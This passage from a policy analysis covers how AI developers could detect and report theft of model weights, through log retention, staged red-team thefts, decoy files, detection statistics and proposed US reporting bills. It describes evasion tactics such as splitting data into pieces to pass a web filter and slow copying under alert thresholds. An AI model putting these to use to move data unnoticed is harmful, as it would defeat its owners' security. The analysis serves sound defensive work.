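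Many companies that discovered an intruder but no sign of copying would announce that they had found "no evidence" of theft. How much this means depends on the logs. Suppose that an intruder was on a storage server for 393 days, that investigators think there is a 50 per cent chance he copied the weights, and that complete logs would show a copy 95 per cent of the time. If the company has logs for the whole period and finds nothing, the chance of theft falls to about 5 per cent. If it has logs for only the last 90 days, and he could have copied the weights on any day, the chance is still about 44 per cent. An auditor should therefore ask which dates the company searched.

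Logs that cover every relevant date can still lack details investigators need. At one company Mandiant investigated, all traffic from one part of the network to the cloud appeared in the logs to come from a single address, so investigators could not tell which machines were compromised.

A company that cannot rule out a theft may have to treat everything the intruder could reach as stolen when it discloses the breach. Mandiant warns that companies without adequate data risk losing customers' trust and facing scrutiny under breach disclosure laws. Under HIPAA, unauthorised access to patient records generally counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that anyone compromised the data. A hospital without logs will struggle to show that, so it has to notify its patients.

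No AI reporting law has an equivalent presumption for weights. The European code comes closest, because it also requires developers to report a breach that they suspect "with reasonable likelihood". A 44 per cent chance of theft would arguably meet that standard, but a 5 per cent chance probably would not. On that reading, a developer with short logs would have to report an intrusion that a developer with complete logs could investigate and dismiss.

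Reporting the worst case is better than silence, but it has drawbacks. If the storage server had held 12 models since March, the developer would have to list all 12 as possibly stolen. Governments would have to prepare for the misuse of 12 models, even though the intruder might have taken one or none. If several developers sent reports like this, officials would find it hard to tell which described a real theft.

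A developer can lower its estimate of the most an intruder could have taken by keeping daily totals of outgoing data long after it deletes the detailed logs. For 10,000 machines, at about 100 bytes per machine per day, a year of totals takes up only 365 MB. If the totals show that no more than 40 GB of unexplained data left the storage server between March and September, a 1 TB model could not have gone out that way, and the developer could limit its report to smaller models and other files on the server. It would still have to check for copying that the totals don't count, such as copying to a drive that someone carried out of the building.

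## Testing whether a theft would be noticed

Even if a developer logs every read of its weights and keeps the logs for years, its staff may still miss a theft. It can test this by staging thefts and counting how many its staff notice. It can also plant decoy files, and it can search its old logs whenever investigators publish new signs of an intruder. All three methods can make a developer look safer than it is.

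### Staging a theft

In an attack exercise, a developer authorises a team to break in and behave like a real intruder. For model weights, a good target is a harmless file of the same size, such as 1 TB of random numbers, stored next to the real weights with the same permissions and logging. The team tries to copy the file to an outside server that the developer controls.

Only a few people should know about the exercise. For each attempt, they note whether a machine recorded the copying, whether an alert went off, whether anyone read the alert, and whether investigators concluded that a model had been copied out. The results can replace the guesses for those steps in the reporting chain. The team should also vary how fast it copies the file. Copying it in a day tests the alerts for sudden surges, while copying it over 122 days tests the alerts on running totals but produces only one result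 in that time.

### CISA's exercises

CISA runs such exercises and publishes some of the results. In 2022 it spent three months inside a large critical infrastructure organisation with the organisation's permission. CISA (2023) reported that its team gained lasting access and moved between several sites. According to The Record's *CISA red-teamed a 'large critical infrastructure organization' and didn't get caught* (2023), the organisation had mature defences and some of its staff knew the outline of the exercise. The organisation still detected nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

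CISA's 2023 exercise at a large federal agency, reported in 2024, is the most informative for weight theft. CISA gave the agency's defenders no notice and imitated a state's hackers. Its team got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, through a phishing email, then took control of the agency's whole Windows network. After reaching its main goals, the team also began using cruder methods to attract attention. The defenders still hadn't uncovered the operation after five months, when CISA told them about it.

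The agency's staff saw parts of the intrusion. EDR software blocked several of the red team's tools, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators investigated odd behaviour on their servers for weeks without telling the security team. The red team noticed the investigation and reinstalled its backdoor elsewhere. Forensic staff wrote a report on the first break-in, but it did not cover how far the red team had spread.

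Many of the records the defenders needed were missing:

- The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the end of the attack phase it had lost those from the first two or three months.
- Equipment faults and limited network capacity left further gaps, and some data went into cold storage before anyone analysed it.
- Nobody at the agency monitored outgoing DNS traffic, the lookups that turn website names into addresses, because staff believed their parent organisation did.
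- Some servers logged the name of each program but not its location, so a malicious copy with a familiar name looked genuine.

A bug in one of the team's tools sent out 8 GB in a single afternoon, and the agency's software did not flag it. A thief sending about that much each day would copy a 1 TB model in 122 days.

The organisation in a third exercise did better. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a red team's attacks on another critical infrastructure organisation over about three months. The defenders found much of the team's activity on Linux servers and removed most of its access, but they began looking only after CISA formally notified the organisation of the flaw the team had used. They missed most of the team's activity on Windows machines.

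CISA then staged 13 events meant to provoke a response, including the theft of 1 GB of mock data. A web filter probably blocked the first attempt, but the team succeeded by sending the data in 100 MB pieces. Hours later the defenders cut off the machine it came from, too late to stop the 1 GB theft but perhaps in time to stop most of a 1 TB copy at the same speed. The test file should therefore be as large as the weights. The exercise also revealed that somebody had switched off an alarm for new administrator accounts.

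Three organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, and CISA may prefer to publish exercises with clear lessons. But these exercises show that trained staff with modern tools can miss an intruder for months.

### Tests of European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires selected financial firms to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). The active attack should last at least 12 weeks, according to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). If the testers get stuck, the few insiders managing the test can give them information or access, known as a "leg-up", so that the later stages still get tested.

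Sinn (2022) estimated in *TIBER-DE*, a presentation for Germany's central bank, that one test takes 145 person-days of outside work, including 100 for the attack itself. At an assumed €1,500 a day, that costs about €218,000, not counting the tested bank's own staff. Each test tries three to five scenarios. In several, testers got in by trying the password "Sommer21" on many accounts. Staff sometimes spotted testers inside a building and let them go.

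The most recent British results come from 13 tests in 2025. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* counts 469 successful attack tactics and lists weak detection of data exfiltration among its findings. It does not report how many tactics the defenders noticed, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate. The firms had rated their threat intelligence, including how they analysed threats, as exceeding their targets.

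European tests have no pass mark. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) presents them as a way for firms to learn, which probably makes firms more candid. Because there is no pass mark, a certificate shows only that a firm completed the test properly. The defenders' own report is more useful to an auditor, because the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance requires it to list what they detected at each step of the attack.

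### What AI developers have published

AI developers have published much less. The European Commission's code calls for signatories to conduct frequent red-teaming (simulated attacks) "as appropriate", to check access controls and find security gaps. It does not call for them to measure how often their staff notice an attack. OpenAI said in 2025 that the security firm SpecterOps was running simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy called for periodic independent testing by expert red-teamers. Neither company appears to have published a detection rate.

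The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face accidentally tested OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. This is a single case, and the models were not trying to copy weights.

### What ten successes prove

Suppose a developer stages ten thefts and its staff notice all ten. If their true detection rate is p, the chance of this result is p^10. The lowest rate that would produce it at least 5 per cent of the time, called the 95 per cent lower bound, is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74. The staff could therefore still miss one theft in four.

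| Thefts noticed | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A firm tested every three years would need almost 30 years to collect ten results, and by then its defences would have changed. A developer can get 59 results a year by running scripts that copy the test file at random times, a little more than once a week on average. But these tests check only whether the logs and alarms respond to that kind of copying, and staff may learn to recognise the script.

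The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten copies made by one team with the same tool and the same stolen password might provide little more evidence than one copy. An auditor should therefore count separate intrusions that use different methods.

Even the lower bound can make a clean record much stronger evidence that no theft occurred. If the ten exercises tested every step up to recognising the theft, multiplying 74 per cent by the 95 per cent chance that the developer reports what it finds gives a 70 per cent chance of a report, compared with 9 per cent in the earlier example. Under a law without a harm condition, a year without a report would then lower the estimated chance of theft from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent, but only for thieves no better than the testers.

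### When defenders know the date

The Commission's regulation requires secrecy because staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. If staff caught 40 per cent of thefts in an ordinary week and 90 per cent when they expected a test, they would have a 35 per cent chance of catching all ten simulated thefts in announced tests, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance in unannounced ones. A perfect score in announced tests is therefore weak evidence that staff would notice a theft in an ordinary week.

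CISA's third exercise had a milder form of the problem, because CISA's warning about the flaw told defenders where to look. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for tested firms, requires the insiders who manage a test to tell the regulator immediately if they suspect that the test is no longer secret. An AI developer could adopt the same rule and discard the affected results.

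Secrecy also has a drawback, because staff who know that unannounced tests happen may mistake a real intruder for a tester and wait for somebody to confirm it. The people who know about the tests in advance therefore need to be reachable at any hour to say which activity isn't part of a test.

### False alarms

Suppose a detection rule checks 10,000 events a day on the systems that hold weights and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them. That makes ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If a theft happens once in five years, staff will see about 18,000 false alarms for every real one.

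Ten alarms a day take five hours to check at half an hour each. After months of false alarms, the person checking them is likely to dismiss a real one quickly. If the rule flags 95 per cent of thefts but staff dismiss three in ten of the real alarms, the developer notices only about 67 per cent of thefts.

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when two signs coincide, such as an unexplained read of a whole model and an unusual total of outgoing data. If the signs are independent and each is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, both will be wrong together about four times a year. But if each catches 90 per cent of thefts, only 81 per cent will set off both. In practice one server migration could trigger both signs, so there would be more than four false alarms a year.

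CISA recommends defining normal behaviour and flagging everything else, because it found that lists of known threats mostly produce unmanageable noise. This approach should work well for model weights, since few accounts have reason to read them.

A developer could catch ten out of ten staged thefts by flagging almost everything for two weeks. An auditor should therefore ask how many false alarms staff handled during the exercises, and whether the detection settings have changed since.

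### Decoy files

A decoy is a file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so almost any attempt to read it is worth investigating. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, discovered a hacker through a 75-cent error in the accounts for computer time. Stoll planted long, fake files about a missile defence project. The hacker, who was selling material to the KGB, stayed connected to read them, which gave the authorities time to trace the call to Germany. A stranger in Pittsburgh later wrote to request documents mentioned only in the fake files.

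An AI developer could store a fake model under the name of its next release, with its own decryption key, and raise an alarm if anyone requests the key. Storing 1 TB costs roughly $25 a month at common cloud prices. Most of the work is making the file believable and dealing with backup and scanning software, which reads every file and would set off the alarm. If the developer exempts the backup account from the alarm, an intruder using that account can read the fake model unnoticed.

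Suppose a storage system holds ten real models and ten identical-looking decoys. A thief who copies one at random has a 50 per cent chance of picking a decoy, and one who copies three at random has an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one. But a spy can watch which files the inference servers load and copy only those, and an insider may already know which models are real. If no decoy has been touched, that is therefore good evidence that a hurried thief has not copied any models, but only weak evidence that a careful one has not.

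The developer does not need to hide its use of decoys. In an experiment with more than 130 professional red-teamers, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues (2021) found that decoys hampered attackers most when the attackers had also been told to expect deception. The experiment measured the attackers' progress, so it does not show how often defenders would notice the attackers.

### Searching old logs

After an investigation, security firms and agencies often publish signs of the intruder, such as server addresses or file fingerprints, and a developer can search its old logs for them. At about $5 per terabyte, a common cloud price, searching a year of the most detailed file-read records in the earlier example (46 TB) would cost about $230. Keeping the logs and investigating the matches costs more.

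A search that finds nothing shows only that the signs it looked for are absent from the surviving logs. In the BRICKSTORM cases, Mandiant did not see the intruders reuse a control server's address from one victim to the next, so a search for another victim's addresses would have found nothing. In CISA's 2023 exercise, the defenders wrote detection rules based on one of the red team's tools. The rules found several similar files but missed all six of the team's other control systems.

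Searching for behaviour works against more intruders. A developer could look for any case where somebody cloned a login server and deleted the copy within an hour, whatever tool they used. Such searches also match some legitimate work, so they produce more false alarms.

A developer can use the traces of an earlier attack exercise to test its searches for past intrusions. Six months after the exercise, the developer gives its defenders a few of the attack team's network addresses and file fingerprints and asks them to work out when the team was inside and what it copied. If they can't find the team, their failure to find a spy is very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

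### Hired testers and state services

A hired team is much weaker than a state service, even when it copies a state's methods. Sinn's estimate includes 100 person-days of attack, which is less than even an OC3 operation would involve. An OC4 operation would involve about 22,000 working days, more than 200 times as many. The Commission's regulation requires testers to respect ethical and legal boundaries, so they cannot bribe employees or threaten their families. CISA's team deliberately left system logs intact in 2023, whereas a spy would probably have wiped some.

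Defenders can also get used to their testers' methods. Staff at the federal agency were used to catching their own internal red team, but CISA's unfamiliar methods got past nearly all their detections. A developer that hires the same firm every year may be measuring how well its staff recognize that firm's methods.

If a small hired team copies the test file unnoticed, a state service could very probably do the same. Catching the team, however, shows only that the developer's staff can catch attackers of about that skill. Repeating the exercise reduces the statistical uncertainty but does not show whether the staff would catch a more skilled attacker.

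A test result should therefore come with a description of the attacker. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on test summaries is a good model because it calls for the methods used, the targets reached and missed, the detections and any help given to the testers. A developer might report that four testers had 100 person-days, started from an ordinary employee's laptop, used no previously unknown software flaws and deleted no logs. The report might add that they tried ten separate ways of copying a 1 TB file from main storage, over periods ranging from one day to one month, and that staff who did not know of the exercise noticed eight of the attempts.

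An auditor can use that to calculate a lower bound of 49 per cent for this kind of attacker. The auditor can also see what the developer did not test, including theft from a server's memory, theft of copies in partners' clouds and theft spread over four months. An auditor could learn none of this from a statement that "independent experts regularly test our security".

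## Reporting rules that do not depend on detection alone

California, New York and Illinois do not require a developer to test its monitoring, keep its logs for a set time or describe the gaps in them. A developer that does these things voluntarily gains little and becomes more likely to find an embarrassing theft. Of the possible changes, dropping the harm condition has the clearest support in Congress, but it fixes only one step of the reporting chain.

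### Three bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill takes its list of critical safety incidents from the state laws but drops the requirement of death or injury from the entry on weights. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not the intruder copied them. They would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The duty would cover every company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.

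The bill would also require a developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to the necessary records, staff and systems. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verification organisation that reports at least every six months. The annual audit checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, so the auditor can't check much about logs if the framework barely covers them. But the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including how developers secure unreleased weights and identify incidents. The Under Secretary could add a logging standard to those requirements without another act of Congress.

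A month earlier, on 25 June, the House received a bill with a wider list of incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), sponsored by the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a developer seven days to report an incident once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one has happened. It would cover theft of weights, and attempted theft if the developer judges that the attempt had a credible prospect of success. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the law covers.

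Moran also joined the Democrat Ted Lieu in introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Covered incidents include loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Press accounts of the bill do not list theft of weights as a covered incident. The bill could still help investigators because it includes a duty to preserve forensic records, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the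 data a running system records about itself), and the government must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review. That duty starts with the order, so it would not preserve the logs of a theft that nobody had noticed.

| Bill | Theft of weights | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Any unauthorised access | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $1 million per violation per day | Yearly audit with access to records |
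| AI Incident Reporting Act | Theft, unauthorised access and credible attempts | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | $2 million per day | Commerce can inspect and subpoena records |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not listed in press accounts | 15 days | $2 million per day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Weights and telemetry, after an emergency order |

Because the FRONTIER Act's penalties accrue daily, a developer that hid a theft for a year could owe about $360 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California.

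Reports under the FRONTIER Act would give the date of the incident, and reports under the AI Incident Reporting Act would give the date of discovery. Both dates are needed to show how long an intruder went unnoticed. Commerce could add the missing date by regulation under either bill, and could also ask developers which dates their logs cover.

None of the three bills had become law by the end of November 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one of its sponsors wanted a committee vote that month. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee after the elections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu, whom House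 Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control.

The FRONTIER Act may change by then. As introduced, it bars states from imposing new obligations on incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month. The states would lose almost nothing on weight theft under either version, because their laws cover only thefts that lead to death or injury. However, the original version would stop New York from dropping that condition later.

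A narrower Senate bill, S. 4656, covers contractors that supply frontier models to a federal department. Its list of incidents includes theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them.

### The incentive not to look

If developers must report any theft they find, even one that has caused no harm, a developer can avoid reporting by not searching its logs. Suppose that finding and removing a thief saves a developer $300 million, mainly by protecting its next model, and that reporting the theft costs it $500 million in lost contracts, lawsuits and investigations. In the illustrative reporting chain, raising the chance of noticing from 0.4 to 0.95 raises the share of thefts the developer recognises from about 10 to 23 per cent. With a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft, looking harder would cost the developer an average of $2.7 million a year, even if the extra monitoring were free. If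 reporting cost only $100 million, the developer would instead gain an average of $2.7 million a year.

Laube and Böhme (2016) examined fines for companies that fail to report breaches in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*. In their model, companies have little reason of their own to report, so a regulator audits them and punishes those that failed to do so. But an audit cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never knew about it. Even on optimistic assumptions about how much reporting reduces losses, they concluded that it may be hard to set the penalty at a level where the law does more good than harm.

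A fine for failing to report can punish developers that did not know their weights had been stolen. Suppose audits uncover a fifth of unreported thefts. A developer that would lose $500 million by reporting then has a financial reason to report only if the fine exceeds $2.5 billion. About ten of every 100 developers that lose their weights recognise the theft. If the fine persuaded all ten to report, audits would uncover 18 of the other 90 thefts, and all 18 fines would fall on developers that were unaware of the theft.

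Fining companies for ignorance gives them a reason to search, but a skilled spy can defeat a careful search, so the fine would partly punish bad luck. The model also seems too pessimistic for weights because it assumes an auditor cannot see what the company knew. With a protected log, an auditor can see that an analyst opened an alarm and closed it the same day. Records of how staff handled alarms would let an auditor distinguish concealment from ignorance in at least some cases.

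There is evidence that companies withhold what they know about cyberattacks. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later exposed. Share values fell by about 3.6 per cent in the month when a withheld attack came to light, against 0.7 per cent for a disclosed one. The researchers inferred that managers withhold the more serious attacks, and estimated that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40 per cent chance of one.

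The comparison has weaknesses. Part of the larger fall may be investors' reaction to the concealment itself, and some companies may not have known about an attack until an outsider exposed it. The data also omit attacks that companies withheld and nobody exposed. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) found an average fall of less than 0.3 per cent around the disclosure of a data breach, which suggests that most companies have little to gain by hiding one. After the SEC's rule took effect, some companies even used the form for material incidents before deciding whether theirs was material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to use a different form. But these studies mostly concern customer data, and a developer whose value depends on a secret model has much more to lose by announcing that a rival state has a copy.

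### Dropping the harm condition

Anthropic's June proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and Arnold and Llerena's proposal would all make the theft of weights reportable even if it caused no harm. This would fix the "reportable" step.

The most serious argument against removing the harm condition is that it would give companies a reason not to look for thefts. In the example above, the condition means that only one theft in 20 has to be reported, which lowers the expected cost of finding one from $500 million to $25 million. The developer would then gain $3.7 million a year by looking harder.

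Dropping the condition multiplies the chance of a report by 20, so this effect would cancel the gain in reports only if it cut developers' chance of noticing a theft from 40 to 2 per cent. Developers also have their own reasons to catch thieves. A smaller drop in detection is still plausible and would leave more intruders in place, so the change should come with rules that make searching compulsory or less costly.

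### A logging minimum and a yearly statement of gaps

A minimum logging requirement fixes the "recorded" and "kept" steps. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's AI office, already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to keep, for at least three years, records that help detect security incidents. India's national computer emergency response team has required organisations to keep logs for 180 days since 2022. A rule for AI developers could be narrower and cover only the systems that store weights or can access them.

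A rule for weights would cover only the few records that concern them, whereas the US government's abandoned 30-month rule, which opponents can cite, covered most kinds of log across whole agencies. The rule should state what the records must show, such as which account read which model and how many bytes were sent out, because a rule that named particular products or file formats would become outdated.

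No minimum will cover everything, so a regulator also needs to know what is missing. In New York, a bank must each year either certify that it materially complied with the department's security rules or acknowledge in writing where it did not, and its highest-ranking executive must sign. An AI developer could similarly state what share of the machines that can reach its weights send logs, how long it keeps each kind of log, and on which dates logging failed.

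Such a statement about logs doesn't need to name machines, since security staff would reasonably object that this tells a thief where to go. Percentages and dates are enough for the regulator, and inspectors can read the detailed list at the developer's offices. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers require on-site review and forbid auditors to copy material. A larger weakness is that the bill's ban on knowingly false statements applies only to the reports developers publish about new models, so Congress would have to extend it to statements about logs. A developer that knowingly made a false statement would then break the law even if nobody proved a theft.

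### Lost logs, unexplained copies and near misses

Reporting laws usually apply to breaches, and a developer with poor records can seldom prove that one happened. A rule could instead require a report when records of a system that holds weights disappear, or when a complete read of a model remains unexplained. This would fix the "recognised" step, because the developer would no longer have to conclude that a theft occurred before reporting.

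Nuclear safeguards work partly in this way. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement, a state must send a special report if unusual circumstances lead it to believe that more than a specified amount of nuclear material may have been lost. The state does not have to show that anyone stole the material. For weights, the equivalent trigger would be an unresolved mismatch between the register of copies and the logs.

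The AI Incident Reporting Act partly follows this approach. It covers credible attempts at theft and near misses, which are serious incidents that were reasonably likely to happen and did not happen only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. For example, an intruder might reach the weights but be arrested for something else before copying them. The developer still has to notice the near miss, so reporting near misses gives more warning of weak defences but does not uncover hidden thefts.

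Giving developers two weeks to explain a read of their model weights before they must report it would spare regulators most reports about crashed servers and forgotten experiments. For example, a developer that had one unexplained read a day and resolved 98 per cent of them within that time would send about seven reports a year, and 20 such developers would send about 150. A developer could still close a case with a poor explanation, so auditors would have to reopen a sample.

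### A duty to search after a warning

After the SolarWinds discovery, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to look for signs of the intruders, disconnect the affected software and report back within a day. CISA has no comparable power over private AI developers. Arnold and Llerena argue that agencies receiving AI incident reports will need powers to investigate serious events, because the first report seldom has the necessary details. A power to order searches would let agencies also investigate developers that have reported nothing.

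The order should require the developer to report by a fixed date that it found the signs, searched and did not find them, or lacked the logs for part of the period. Failing to answer would itself break the rule, so the regulator would no longer have to interpret silence. If every large developer answered the same warning, the authorities would also learn how many had missed an intruder. The collapse of Arthur Andersen made a similar count possible for accounting fraud.

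This addresses the failure to notice an intrusion, but only if somebody has a warning to give. Intelligence agencies may refuse to share one because the spies could learn from it how they were discovered. Agencies can often describe a method, such as the cloning of login servers, without revealing how they know of it, and can brief a few cleared employees on the rest.

### Notices from cloud and network providers

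A cloud provider may see activity that the developer cannot, such as a copy between two customers' storage accounts. The GDPR already requires a company that processes personal data for another to tell its client about a breach without undue delay. German telecommunications law requires providers to inform a customer when they learn of disruptions coming from the customer's system. A similar rule for weights would require a cloud provider to tell the developer and the authority about any sign that somebody had accessed the files. The FRONTIER Act's confidential reporting channel accepts reports from members of the public as well as developers, so providers could use it, but the Act does not require them to.

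Outside tips bypass most of the developer's own chain. If a duty on providers raised the chance of such a tip from 5 to 15 per cent, the chance of a report in the illustrative example would rise from about 14 to 23 per cent, with no change in the developer's monitoring.

Customers may fear that a reporting duty would lead providers to read their traffic. The duty can be limited to what a provider already knows from running its service, without requiring it to inspect content. This leaves out much that a provider could find by searching, and a provider has a motive to stay quiet if the thief is its own employee. Requiring notice to the authority as well as the developer makes staying quiet slightly harder, since more people at the provider have to know about the incident.

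### Protection for honest late reports

A developer that finds a two-year-old theft may fear that its report will become evidence of two years of negligence. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar courts and regulators from using a report against the developer that sent it. The government could still use the information to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, and others could sue on evidence they obtained independently. CIRCIA gives its reports similar protection. The AI bill also allows a first report while facts are incomplete, which suits a case where the logs no longer exist. The protections in both address the "reported" step, and because they make finding a theft less risky for the developer, they also weaken the incentive not to look.

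The drawback is that a careless company gets the same protection as a careful one. The bill bars governments from using a report even to regulate the developer, so an agency that learned from a report that a company kept no logs might have to prove it again from other records. The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is better designed. It can waive the whole punitive part of a fine if a company found its violation through a systematic search, disclosed it within 21 days and corrected it, but only 75 per cent if the company found it some other way. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that reported their own violations tended to improve their environmental performance afterwards. The facilities chose to report, so the policy may have attracted those that were already improving.

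A rule for weights could fully protect a developer that met the logging minimum and found the theft by searching, and give less protection to one that learned of it from a journalist. Employees need protection too. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that protected whistleblowers across the industry. The bill as introduced dropped that protection, although an engineer could use its public reporting channel.

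### Burden, secrecy and duplicate reports

The debate over CIRCIA is the best preview of industry's objections. In 2024 CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, produce about 210,000 reports over the period it studied, and cost industry $1.4 billion. That is roughly $6,700 per report, including the time organisations would spend reading the rule. Companies asked for a narrower rule and a form that several agencies would accept.

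The complaint about the volume of reports matters little for the few companies that train the largest models. The demand on the developer's security team is more serious, because the team is also trying to remove the intruder during the first 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report after the company has dealt with the incident. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports of less urgent events, but that seems unsuitable for weight theft, because a government needs to know which model was stolen.

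Duplicate reporting is a problem. The Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force in 2023, run by 22 agencies, and seven more proposed. CIRCIA lets a company skip its report if it has sent substantially similar information to another agency that has an agreement with CISA. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws. Either approach would work for AI developers, but a shared form should not be limited to the few facts that all agencies want. For example, an AI office may need a hash of a model file to identify a stolen copy, though a data protection authority has no use for it.

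An office that collects reports of stolen models and unrepaired weaknesses is itself worth spying on. In January 2024 an intruder used a flaw in an edge device to break into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken data. Under the FRONTIER Act, only people with a specific need to know would have access to the reports. Starting in 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President a yearly report on incidents, containing anonymised, aggregated information. This protects developers, but the law should also require the office to tell other developers the intruder's method within a fixed number of days, without naming the victim.

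### The reporting chain under three laws

The table uses illustrative values for a skilled outsider to show what the main options would change. The first two rows repeat the earlier example. In the third row, a law requires developers to log reads of weights, key releases and egress, including on equipment that cannot run EDR, and to keep those records for 30 months in a store that intruders cannot edit. Suppose this raises the chance that a theft leaves a record to 0.9, the chance that the record survives to 0.9, and the chance that investigators recognise it as a theft of weights to 0.8. The chance that someone notices stays at 0.4, because the law does not require anyone to read the logs.

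| Law | Recorded | Kept | Noticed | Recognised | Reportable | Reported | Chance of a report | Chance of theft after a silent year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a harm condition | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Without one | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.95 | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Without one, with a logging minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.95 | 24.6% | 7.7% |

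Of 100 thefts, the authorities would hear of fewer than one under the first law, about nine under the second and about 25 under the third. Adding a logging minimum before removing the harm condition would raise the chance of a report only to 1.2 per cent, although it would still help the developer and its auditor.

The third law also holds up fairly well if developers respond by looking less. If the chance of noticing fell by half, to 0.2, a report would still follow 12 per cent of thefts, more than under the second law with no fall in the chance of noticing. If a duty to search after warnings and to report unexplained copies instead raised the chance of noticing to 0.7, a report would follow 43 per cent of thefts. A year without a report would then lower the estimated chance of theft from 10 to 5.9 per cent.
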